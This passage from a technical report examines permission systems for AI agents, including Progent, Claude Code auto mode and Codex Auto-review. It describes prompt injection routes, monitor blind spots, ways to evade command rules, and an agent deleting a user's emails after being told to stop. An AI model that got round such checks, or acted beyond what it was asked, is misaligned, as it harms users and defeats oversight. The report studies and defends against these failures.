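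Villa and colleagues criticised an earlier version of Progent because planted text might lead the model to loosen the rules during an update. The solver prevents this as long as the approver refuses the change. But the proof doesn't show that the first policy was sensible or that the approver made good decisions. In the to-do example, an attacker could still get a false statement into the Slack summary, because the policy allows the agent to post it.

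### Progent's results and the choice of approver

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent. Shi and colleagues report that the agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as without Progent. OpenAI's GPT-4o both ran the agents and wrote the policies.

The researchers accepted every expansion in these tests to simulate a careless user. The solver's classification therefore did not affect which policies took effect, and the low attack success rates mainly reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine tools. When the researchers wrote the rules by hand, using their own knowledge of the tools, no attacks on ASB succeeded.

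The researchers also compared four ways of handling updates on AgentDojo.

| Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Keep the first policy throughout | 2.5% |
| Accept narrowings, refuse every expansion | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Accept every update | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Accepting every update improved utility (the share of ordinary tasks completed) and security compared with keeping the first policy. Updates can improve security because some of them narrow the policy, for example by limiting Slack messages to one person. Refusing every expansion gave the best security of the three automatic settings, but it would have stopped the to-do task after the first step, because the agent could have found Alice's list but not acted on it.

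The 0% in the last row depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness, would never let the agent send money to just anyone, and would reject a malicious address. A tired reviewer might not do as well.

Shi and colleagues conclude that approval takes little effort, because only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. But the effort depends on the tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. An agent that often works from to-do lists would probably need approval more often.

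### Tasks that change along the way

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a prompt to log in before paying. The tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has more tools to choose from. The researchers tested an earlier version of Progent with several models.

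| Model | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0% |

Progent stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also kept the agent from doing most of its work. According to Li and colleagues, Progent had trouble setting accurate permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar result with two smaller models, which completed less than 7% of AgentDyn's tasks with Progent. CaMeL, which fixes its plan before the agent reads anything, completed no tasks in Li and colleagues' test. Updating the rules therefore helped, but not enough to make the agent useful.

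Newer models may write better rules, and Progent has changed since Li and colleagues tested it. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping. Agents that could ask for confirmation might have completed more tasks with Progent, but the user would have had to answer their questions.

### Rules that allow more than the task needs

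A low attack success rate can also hide rules that are too loose. If an agent ignores a malicious email, the attack fails even when the policy would have allowed the harmful action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures unnecessary permissions directly. For each AgentDojo task, its program generates tool calls that the task doesn't need and checks whether a defence would allow them. It gives more weight to calls that would do more harm, so an unnecessary payment counts for more than an unnecessary look at a calendar.

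In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a regular rent payment. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200, so the agent only needs permission to change the payment to 1,200. Progent also allowed the agent to change it to 0, 0.01 or 12,000, both when Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the rules and when the smaller Haiku 4.5 did.

Sharma and colleagues also tested AC4A, in which a model writes the policy once, from the user's request and the tool descriptions. With Sonnet 5, AC4A allowed the same wrong amounts. With Haiku 4.5, it refused all of them but also refused the correct amount, 1,200. AC4A's model couldn't have known the correct amount, because only the notice contained it. Progent's model could have used the notice to limit the payment to 1,200, but it didn't. Even that rule would have depended on the notice being genuine, since a forged one could contain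 any amount.

This is only one task, and the five defences that Sharma and colleagues tested varied widely in how much unnecessary permission they left open. The amount also changed when the researchers repeated the same questions, and it depended on which model wrote the rules or judged the calls. A company that wants to know what its agent could have done on a past task would have to save the policy for every task, because generating a policy again might produce a different one.

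### Combining generated rules with a company's own

Progent lets a company add permanent rules that take priority over the model's. The model's rules apply only to calls that the permanent rules don't explicitly allow or forbid. A permanent rule against changing vendors' bank details would therefore hold whatever the model wrote.

The accounts agent's permanent permission to pay ordinary invoices would also apply when the bookkeeper had only asked for a summary, so the false 320-dollar bill would still go through. To prevent this, the company could remove that permission from its permanent rules, keep the spending limits there as prohibitions, and let the model permit payments only for tasks that involve paying someone. It could also change Progent to apply the stricter of the two policies to every call. The agent would then need permission from both the company and the current task to pay.

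## A model approves actions under written criteria

A company might want its accounts agent to answer suppliers' emails but never to send them anything confidential. A program can check a payment against a limit and a vendor list, but it has no similar way to determine whether a paragraph is confidential. A policy generator doesn't solve this, because a program must be able to check the rules it produces. The bookkeeper could recognize confidential material, but only by reading every email. In the last of the four approaches, people write their criteria in ordinary language and a model applies them to each action before it runs. The model is a classifier, since it sorts actions into allowed and blocked.

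### Why use a model as the approver

Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, so it checks the two-hundredth request of the day as closely as the first. It can also compare an action with what the user asked for. In an example from Anthropic's own offices, someone asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing information. The agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked it because the role didn't match the request. A fixed rule could have banned that role altogether, but administrators sometimes need it.

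Rules that match the wording of a command also miss commands written in an unexpected way. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push", which publishes code changes, doesn't apply if the agent puts an option between "git" and "push". A classifier can instead assess what the command would do.

Drawing on OpenAI's experience, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that people who face too many approval prompts find workarounds, some of which are worse than an imperfect reviewer. Some users switch off Codex's restrictions completely. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it can write.

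People still decide the criteria, and a company can keep one set for all its tasks instead of generating a new one for each request. But a classifier is less predictable than a Cedar rule, so an auditor can learn from old criteria what the company wanted but can't determine exactly what the classifier would have allowed.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented system of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three levels of checks.

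Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed permission rules before the classifier reviews an action. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do actions the user has specifically allowed. The user's prohibitions block actions, and "ask" rules require the user's approval. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier.

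At the second level, the agent can create and edit files inside the project folder without review. Anthropic reasons that programmers can inspect and reverse these edits through version control. Claude Code now makes an exception for certain protected files.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt. The action runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the filter, so Claude Code uses the slower reasoning stage only for those the filter flags.

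A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. This limits how long a misled agent can keep trying variations, but an unattended run has no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run at the threshold. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which is more convenient but removes a useful stopping point.

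### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose and tool results, which include web pages, emails and file contents.

Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't argue for its own action, for example by claiming that the user approved it earlier. Removing the tool results is the classifier's main protection against prompt injection. Suppose a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to a stranger, and the agent tries to. The classifier sees the user's request and the attempt to send the file, but not the page, so it can't be misled by the page's text. It can still recognise that the user never asked for the file to be sent.

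If only the agent reads a piece of text, that text can't directly fool the model that approves its actions. This answers part of Wang and colleagues' objection to using one model to guard another. The text could still lead the agent to make a tool call that looks reasonable.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also received the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overreaching actions, perhaps because the agent's account of events biased it. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

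Withholding tool results from the classifier means it often can't tell where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the agent may have looked up the right job, picked one with a similar name or invented the ID. With the accounts agent, the classifier would see the bookkeeper's instruction to pay this week's invoices and a request to pay 4,800 dollars into a certain account. Without the vendor list or the supplier's email, it couldn't tell which of them the account number came from, so the simple program that compares the two account numbers would do better.

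Claude Code now passes the classifier some facts by other routes. For example, before a command that might discard unsaved work, it checks whether any exists and passes the answer to the classifier. A company can also attach its own notes to a tool's result, so the payment program could report that the account number doesn't match the vendor list. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of guidance for the agent. That file can come with a downloaded project, so the classifier may read text written by a stranger.

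Withholding material from the classifier does not protect the agent, which still has to read it. A separate probe therefore scans each tool result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it finds signs of injection. An attacker has to get past the probe and mislead the agent into making a tool call that the classifier accepts.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. The first agent writes the second agent's instructions, but they appear where a user's message would, so everything in them looks authorised. The classifier reviews the task when the first agent hands it over, while the task can still be compared with what the real user said. It reviews the second agent's actions again at the end, in case that agent read something that misled it.

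### The criteria people can edit

Anthropic supplies most of the classifier's instructions, including how to interpret a command and how to recognise a user's consent. In the March version, users could fill in three slots: a description of the trusted environment (the organisation's code repositories, storage and internal services), a list of what to block, and a list of exceptions. By default, the classifier trusted only the repository the agent was working in and had more than twenty block rules, against actions such as destroying data, weakening security and interfering with other people's work.

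Anthropic later divided the block rules in two. A soft denial gives way to an exception or to a specific request from the user, while a hard denial does not. Sending data to an untrusted destination falls under a built-in hard denial, so a user who really wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A company could write criteria like these for its accounts agent:

| Type | Example |
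|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Our bank and our vendor database are internal services |
| Hard denial | Never send one supplier's prices to another supplier |
| Soft denial | Do not pay an invoice more than a week before it is due |
| Exception | Pay the electricity company early if it offers a discount |

The bookkeeper could override the soft denial by asking for a particular invoice to go out today. "Sort out the invoices" would not be enough, because Anthropic tells the classifier to accept only a message that directly and specifically describes the action. She could also add a temporary restriction by writing "don't pay anyone until I'm back". The classifier checks the conversation for such restrictions each time it reviews an action, so one can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message that contained it. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for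 any restriction that must hold.

It gives the same advice to organisations. Claude Code combines the company's criteria with each developer's, and a developer's exception can override the company's soft denial. People can also easily remove the built-in soft denials by accident, including those against changing live systems, because a new list replaces them all unless it contains a marker that means "keep the defaults".

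Claude Code can also draft the criteria from the project's files and the commands the agent has recently run. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole and can edit it afterwards. If the user accepts it without reading it, a model has in effect both written and applied the criteria.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions and reported percentages, which convert into the approximate counts below.

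| Test set | Mistake | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless call blocked | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous action allowed | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous action allowed | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

The second stage removed about 810 needless blocks, but it also let through 39 more thefts and five or six more overreaching actions. That trade is reasonable for a programmer who would otherwise switch the checks off. A company that loses money with each mistake might prefer to use the filter alone and accept the interruptions.

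The 52 overreaching actions are the most realistic test of danger, but also the smallest. Nine misses out of 52 give a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would take this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that performed better overall. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably worse for those who had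 been reviewing every action carefully.

### Deliberately ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested consent, in an independent study called *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request permitted a definite set of targets, and similar targets nearby were forbidden, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same number. The wording ranged from naming the exact target to remarking that some old items "could use attention".

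The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, 142 of which affected a target outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%. The researchers stress that this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be difficult, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Still, in its March article, Anthropic gave vague requests to clean up branches and cancel a job as examples of cases that auto mode would block. In this test, auto mode missed 17 of 22 unsafe actions on branches and 17 of 32 on jobs.

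The classifier reviewed 91 of the unsafe actions and allowed 64 of those. The other 51 unsafe actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never reviewed. For example, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent could delete the job's entry from a file, with the same effect. The check therefore failed Anderson's requirement that it run every time.

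The test's design probably exaggerates this gap, because the simulated systems kept their live records in the project folder. On a real computing cluster, editing a local file might not cancel anything. But a company that keeps such records there should move them or add a rule that makes the agent ask before editing them.

The classifier also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it reviewed. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. Most of the improvement came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the classifier often stopped the agent from acting on live systems. Claude Opus labelled the actions as safe or unsafe using the researchers' lists of permitted targets, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they checked. The test used the version of auto mode available in spring 2026, which Anthropic has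 since changed.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions. When it requests an action outside the sandbox, such as contacting a website, a second Codex agent reviews the request in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex ran 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, it would have had to ask 720 times.

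Codex's reviewer differs from auto mode's mainly in what it receives. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, it usually gets the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, and it can look up missing information without changing anything. Codex withholds only the agent's private reasoning. This reviewer could discover that the account number for the 4,800-dollar payment came from an email, not the vendor list. But the email could also contain text meant to influence the reviewer, which is the risk that Anthropic's design avoids.

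Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) leaves open how much information developers should give a monitor that approves an agent's actions. Extra information can expose the monitor to prompt injection and make it slower, more expensive and less accurate.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. Its refusal rate for prompt injection falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious. They don't state how many cases they used. The tests don't show whether Auto-review is better than Anthropic's reviewer, which had a worse result on overreaching actions, because Anthropic used real cases.

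People can edit Auto-review's written policy too, and an organisation's version takes precedence over an individual's. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer considers this approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

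Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect systems like it to offer firm guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox without requesting anything.

### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic hired two outside companies to test auto mode and published their results in August 2026. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and withheld a second set. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public.

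On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those caught before. Anthropic had never received these attacks, so the gain suggests a real improvement. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though this may somewhat overstate the improvement because it includes attacks Anthropic had been able to study. Anthropic points out that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

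Apollo Research's own account contains no miss rates, but it does describe a timing problem. A monitor that blocks a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop a lot of harmless work, but one that waits until the agent publishes the change has fewer chances to catch it. Apollo sells its own monitoring software and is looking for more customers for this kind of test, so it isn't disinterested either.

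The second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each. It counted an attack as successful if the attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or stolen data.

| Agent | Attack success without a reviewer | Attack success with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (137 attempts) | 5.83% (42 attempts) |

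These results are stronger evidence about the models than about their reviewers. If each Claude model faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. Auto-review had many more attacks to block, and it prevented about 70% of those that would otherwise have succeeded. The zero success rate with auto mode is good for Claude Code's users, but it is weak evidence about how well the classifier would restrain an agent that an attacker had already misled.

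Another reason for caution is that Anthropic commissioned the comparison and makes one of the two products. The sample is also small, because ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. Finding no successful attacks in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with about 4% of similar scenarios containing an attack that works. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. It tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so they had not been tried on any of the tested models before. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results.

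Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts that any classifier could recognise a malicious software package if a project's instructions presented installing it as a routine step in running the tests. The command would look normal and fit the user's request. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm if someone misled the agent.

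### From research preview to default

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for one type of subscription and recommended using it in isolated environments. After the outside tests and a comparison with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. An update on 22 October announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Administrators of Enterprise accounts would get an email before the change reached them. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this. One exception is organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law, where sessions still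 start with manual approval.

Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. A company could let the classifier judge the accounts agent's emails and still use an "ask" rule to send every payment above 500 dollars to the bookkeeper for approval.

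## Can injected text change the rules?

If someone could remove the "ask" rule for payments above 500 dollars, they wouldn't need to fool the bookkeeper, because the agent would never ask her. An outsider who can only send emails can't edit the rule, but there are four ways an email could still change what the agent is allowed to do. A model that writes rules might read the email. The agent might read it and then edit the rules. The rule might be only a sentence in the agent's context, where instructions in the email could override it. Or a person might approve one misleading request, and the program might save that answer as a lasting permission.

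### A policy generator reads the email

An email can change the rules only if the generator's input includes outsiders' text and the program applies the generated rules without a further check. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the accounts agent to pay this week's invoices, and the company gives the generator the whole inbox so that it can name the exact suppliers. A false invoice could lead the generator to add its sender as a permitted payee. The checking program, working correctly, would then allow the payment.

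The simplest remedy is to keep outsiders' text away from the generator, as Conseca does. The developer must consider who wrote each piece of text, as well as which tool delivered it. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agents' rules, warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. For instance, the company's vendor database might have reliable account numbers but also a notes field where staff paste text from emails. The generator should receive the account numbers but not the notes.

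Some tasks need rules that depend on outside text. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to find out why a service keeps crashing. The evidence may be in a log file nobody mentioned, and only that log can show which files the agent needs next. Similarly, a rule that accepts a payee only from the user's own request blocks "pay the bill from this sender" whenever the payee's details are in the bill. Xiang and colleagues call this a security paradox, because the updates that make an agent useful also let untrusted text influence its rules.

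They would have a model judge these updates from the proposed change, written in a fixed format, and a record of the agent's steps, without showing it the email or web page that prompted the change. For the accounts agent, the judge might see the bookkeeper's request and "add vendor 219, limit 300 dollars". They also suggest that the agent predict, before opening a source, whether it should contain instructions. An installation guide should, but an invoice probably shouldn't, so the system would reject any instructions found in the invoice.

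These proposals are untested, and an attacker may still choose some values in a fixed format. A vendor number from the company's database leaves less room for manipulation than a name the vendor wrote. Under Progent's update rule, a solver identifies every expansion and an approver has to accept it, so the rule doesn't depend on a judge recognising the attack.

### The agent can edit its own rules

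Injected text can change stored rules if the agent can edit them and the checking program applies the change before anyone reviews it. In the accounts department, the policy file might be in the same shared folder as the agent's draft payment schedule. An email could then trick the agent into "correcting" the payment limit along with the schedule, and the program would enforce the wrong limit.

Proofs that a checking program works correctly may not cover cases where the agent can change the rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does not extend its guarantee to policies that let an agent modify them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a real example in which the coding agent Amp could edit the settings file that listed the commands it could run without asking. They recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring a person to approve any change.

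In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that injected content could switch off the approval requirement in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-53773, with Microsoft's Visual Studio 2022 as the affected product and version 17.14.12 as the first without the flaw.

Copilot also runs in VS Code, another Microsoft program for writing code. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the review step there was not enough because Copilot saved each edit before the user could review it and choose whether to keep or undo it. This works well for a paragraph of text, but a changed setting may take effect before the user has read it.

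GitHub reports that VS Code then stopped the agent from editing files outside the project folder. The next change, described in Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), was to require the user's confirmation before the agent edits sensitive files, such as configuration files. Users can set patterns for which files need confirmation, according to GitHub (2025). heise online's *Visual Studio Code 1.104* adds that files outside the project folder count as sensitive by default.

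The person confirming a change to a settings file still has to understand what the changed line does. The list of protected files is also a setting, so it has to include the file that stores it. The protection also has to cover every way the agent can write to a file, including shell commands and the editing tool.

An organisation can avoid some of these problems by keeping its most important settings elsewhere. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) describes a setting that stops Copilot's command-line program and VS Code from automatically skipping permission prompts. Administrators put it in a separate repository for the whole enterprise, and Copilot downloads it for licensed users. Administrators can also deliver Copilot settings through the software that manages a company's Windows and Mac computers, or in a file on machines without such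 software (GitHub, 2026). The file gives the least protection if the agent runs under an account that can edit the file.

### The rule is only text in the agent's context

A rule that exists only in the agent's context can fail without an attacker, either because the model gives more weight to other text or because the rule drops out of the context. Suppose the bookkeeper types "ask me before paying anything over 500 dollars" into the chat, and no program enforces this. A persuasive email could outweigh her instruction, or the instruction could drop out of the context during a long afternoon of work.

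Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described a failure of this kind in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Willison quotes her instruction as ending "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the context to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Her screenshots show the agent continuing after she told it several times to stop. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Yue had to run to the computer and that she called the episode a "rookie mistake".

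The explanation comes from Yue, who was unsure about part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something. Nothing outside the model enforced her instruction. A program that held every deletion until she approved it would have protected her emails whether her instruction disappeared or another one outweighed it. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, and Yue said the problem arose only with the larger one. Her messages telling it to stop were also only text in the context, so an emergency stop should cut off the agent's access from outside the model.

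Text in an agent's long-term memory has the same weakness and lasts longer. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let an untrusted document or website plant lasting instructions in the app's memory. An email could lead the accounts agent to save a false note that a supplier's invoices need no checking. The note might affect a payment weeks later, when nobody would connect it with the email. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest having a person accept each memory before the agent saves it. The checking program should also ignore the agent's notes when deciding whether to allow a payment.

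### A mistaken approval becomes a lasting permission

An attacker can gain a standing permission if false information leads a person to approve an action and the program saves a rule that covers more than that action. Suppose a bookkeeper sees a request to pay a paper supplier 700 dollars for a delivery that never happened, and she clicks "always allow". That mistake costs 700 dollars, but if the saved rule covers every payment to the supplier, the agent can also pay later false invoices without asking her.

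*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed that falsified data can mislead an agent that is still doing the user's task. The Hacker News points out that the resulting request can look routine to the approver too.

An effect-bound approval limits the damage to one action. If the bookkeeper also wants to grant a lasting permission, the program should ask about that separately and show her everything the new rule would allow.

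*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two designs in which saving an "always allow" answer cannot weaken a prohibition. The program can save permission for only the exact call it asked about, or it can rank the saved permission no higher than any prohibition, so that a matching prohibition always wins. The paper studies untrustworthy services that answer permission prompts on a user's behalf and does not cover prompt injection, but its result is still useful here because a saved rule has the same effect whatever led to the approval.

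Each payment approval should also work only once. If permission for an exact call never expired, the agent could send the same amount to the same account every day. Ranking saved permissions below prohibitions doesn't protect the 500-dollar "ask" rule, because an "always allow" answer is meant to prevent further questions. That rule stays in force if the program follows the stricter of the answers from the company's layer and the bookkeeper's layer.

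### The formal condition

Let T be the trusted input and U the untrusted input, such as suppliers' emails. If a procedure G produces the policy, untrusted input cannot affect the policy when:

G(T, U) = G(T, U′) for every T, U and U′

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. The term usually refers to keeping secrets from leaking, but it applies equally to keeping untrusted text from affecting the rules. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) explains that showing a violation takes two runs. For the accounts agent, both runs would have the same request, tool descriptions and vendor list, but one inbox would contain an extra malicious email. If the resulting policies differed, the email would have affected the rules. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so both runs must also use the same random choices.

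A program that watches only one run cannot detect such a difference, so developers have to ensure noninterference through the design. The simplest way is never to give U to the procedure, so that the policy is G(T). Developers also have to sort the input into T and U correctly. If the bookkeeper pastes a supplier's email into her request, the supplier's text becomes part of T.

A second condition covers updates that may depend on untrusted input. The three outcomes have an order of strictness, allow < ask < deny. Let s(P, c) be the outcome that policy P gives for tool call c. A change from P to P′ may take effect automatically only if:

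s(P′, c) ≥ s(P, c) for every tool call c

Any other change needs approval through a channel that the untrusted input does not control. The agent can't give the approval itself, and the approver must see the actual rule change, not just the agent's description of it. The approver can still make a mistake, so this condition guarantees only that nobody loosens the rules without the approver's decision.

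Shi and colleagues compare which calls the old and new policies allow. This report's version of the comparison also protects "ask" rules. Fei and colleagues use the same order of strictness for companies that want to preserve approval prompts. They also describe a weaker test, which requires only that every denied call stay denied. The two tests produce different results for some changes to the accounts agent's policy.

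| Change | Does every denied call stay denied? | Does every outcome stay at least as strict? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask above 300 dollars instead of 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Ask above 900 dollars instead of 500 | Yes | No |
| Add a payee to the vendor list | No | No |
| Delete the rule against changing bank details | Yes, because of default deny | Yes, because of default deny |

The last change passes both tests, but it would remove the safeguard against a careless permission that someone adds later. It's safer never to delete a prohibition automatically, even a redundant one. Fei and colleagues' proposed repair for Claude Code follows this rule for updates that arrive with an answer to a permission prompt.

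They prove that if the program doesn't record who wrote each rule, no safe test can be weaker than requiring every denied call to stay denied. Such a program can't distinguish the finance director's rules from a plug-in's, so it has to protect all of them. If it labels each rule with its author, it can let authors remove only their own rules. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, already labels the rules that come from extensions, and when an extension stops, it deletes that extension's rules and no others.

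Fei and colleagues' conditions correctly predicted whether the user's restrictions would survive in all 13 permission designs they examined from ten agent systems. The repair would disrupt little existing software, since only two of the 2,227 plug-ins they collected send rule updates.

*ActGov* (2026) allows more flexibility by letting a model propose changes to the rules. Before the system uses the new set, a solver checks that it preserves certain fixed requirements. For the accounts agent, one requirement could be that it never pays an account missing from the vendor list, and no proposal could remove that protection. But the model draws on records of past tasks and attacks, which may contain outsiders' text. That text could still mislead the model into raising the payment limit if no fixed requirement covered that limit.

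### Harm that needs no change to the rules

Even if attackers can't change the rules, they can look for harmful actions the rules allow. Shi and colleagues state that Progent doesn't defend against attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into favouring the attacker's product among several valid options. If the accounts agent is allowed to order paper from either of two approved suppliers, a misleading product description could make it choose the worse one.

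An attacker may also be able to corrupt one detail of a permitted action. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay a friend back for flowers, and the agent looks up the price online. If the policy checks only who receives the money, a false price could make the agent pay the friend too much.

Separate actions can also add up to something the user never authorised, as *Local Allow, Global Deny* argues. The accounts agent's monthly limits address this for payments, but they wouldn't stop it from revealing a confidential contract in pieces over several emails. *AgentCap* (2026), which proposes signed permissions for agents, acknowledges that its checks cannot compensate for a policy that allows too much or a source the company wrongly trusts.

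An attacker may instead want the agent to do less. The two formal conditions don't prevent this, since a policy that blocks everything satisfies both. For example, a false email saying that a supplier has closed could lead a model to remove the agent's permission to pay that supplier. Because this change only narrows the policy, it would take effect without approval, and the supplier might stop deliveries when its bill went unpaid.

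Permissions can also shrink gradually. In *APPA* (2026), labels on information determine who may see it and how far the system trusts it. If an agent reads one document open to the bookkeeper and the finance director, and another open to the bookkeeper and the office manager, it may then share what it has learned only with the bookkeeper. New information can never widen the agent's permissions, but a single suspicious email can reduce them. Spending limits can have a similar effect. In *Agenra*, an authorised attempt counts towards a quota even if the tool fails. This is prudent when nobody knows whether a payment went through, but a series of failed payments could use up the accounts agent's daily limit.

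The company can have the program notify the bookkeeper whenever a later change narrows the policy and blocks something the first policy allowed. She could then set the false email aside and restart the task with the first policy, which came from trusted input. If the blocked bill is for insurance, missing the payment could cost the company more than paying a false invoice.

### A checklist for out-of-band rules

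A company can use five checks to find out whether its rules are really beyond the agent's reach.

- Separate storage: Keep the policy, the vendor list and any other facts that the checking program relies on outside the agent's working folders, memory and conversation. Fei and colleagues advise Claude Code users to put their prohibitions in managed settings, for example, because no answer to a permission prompt can change those.
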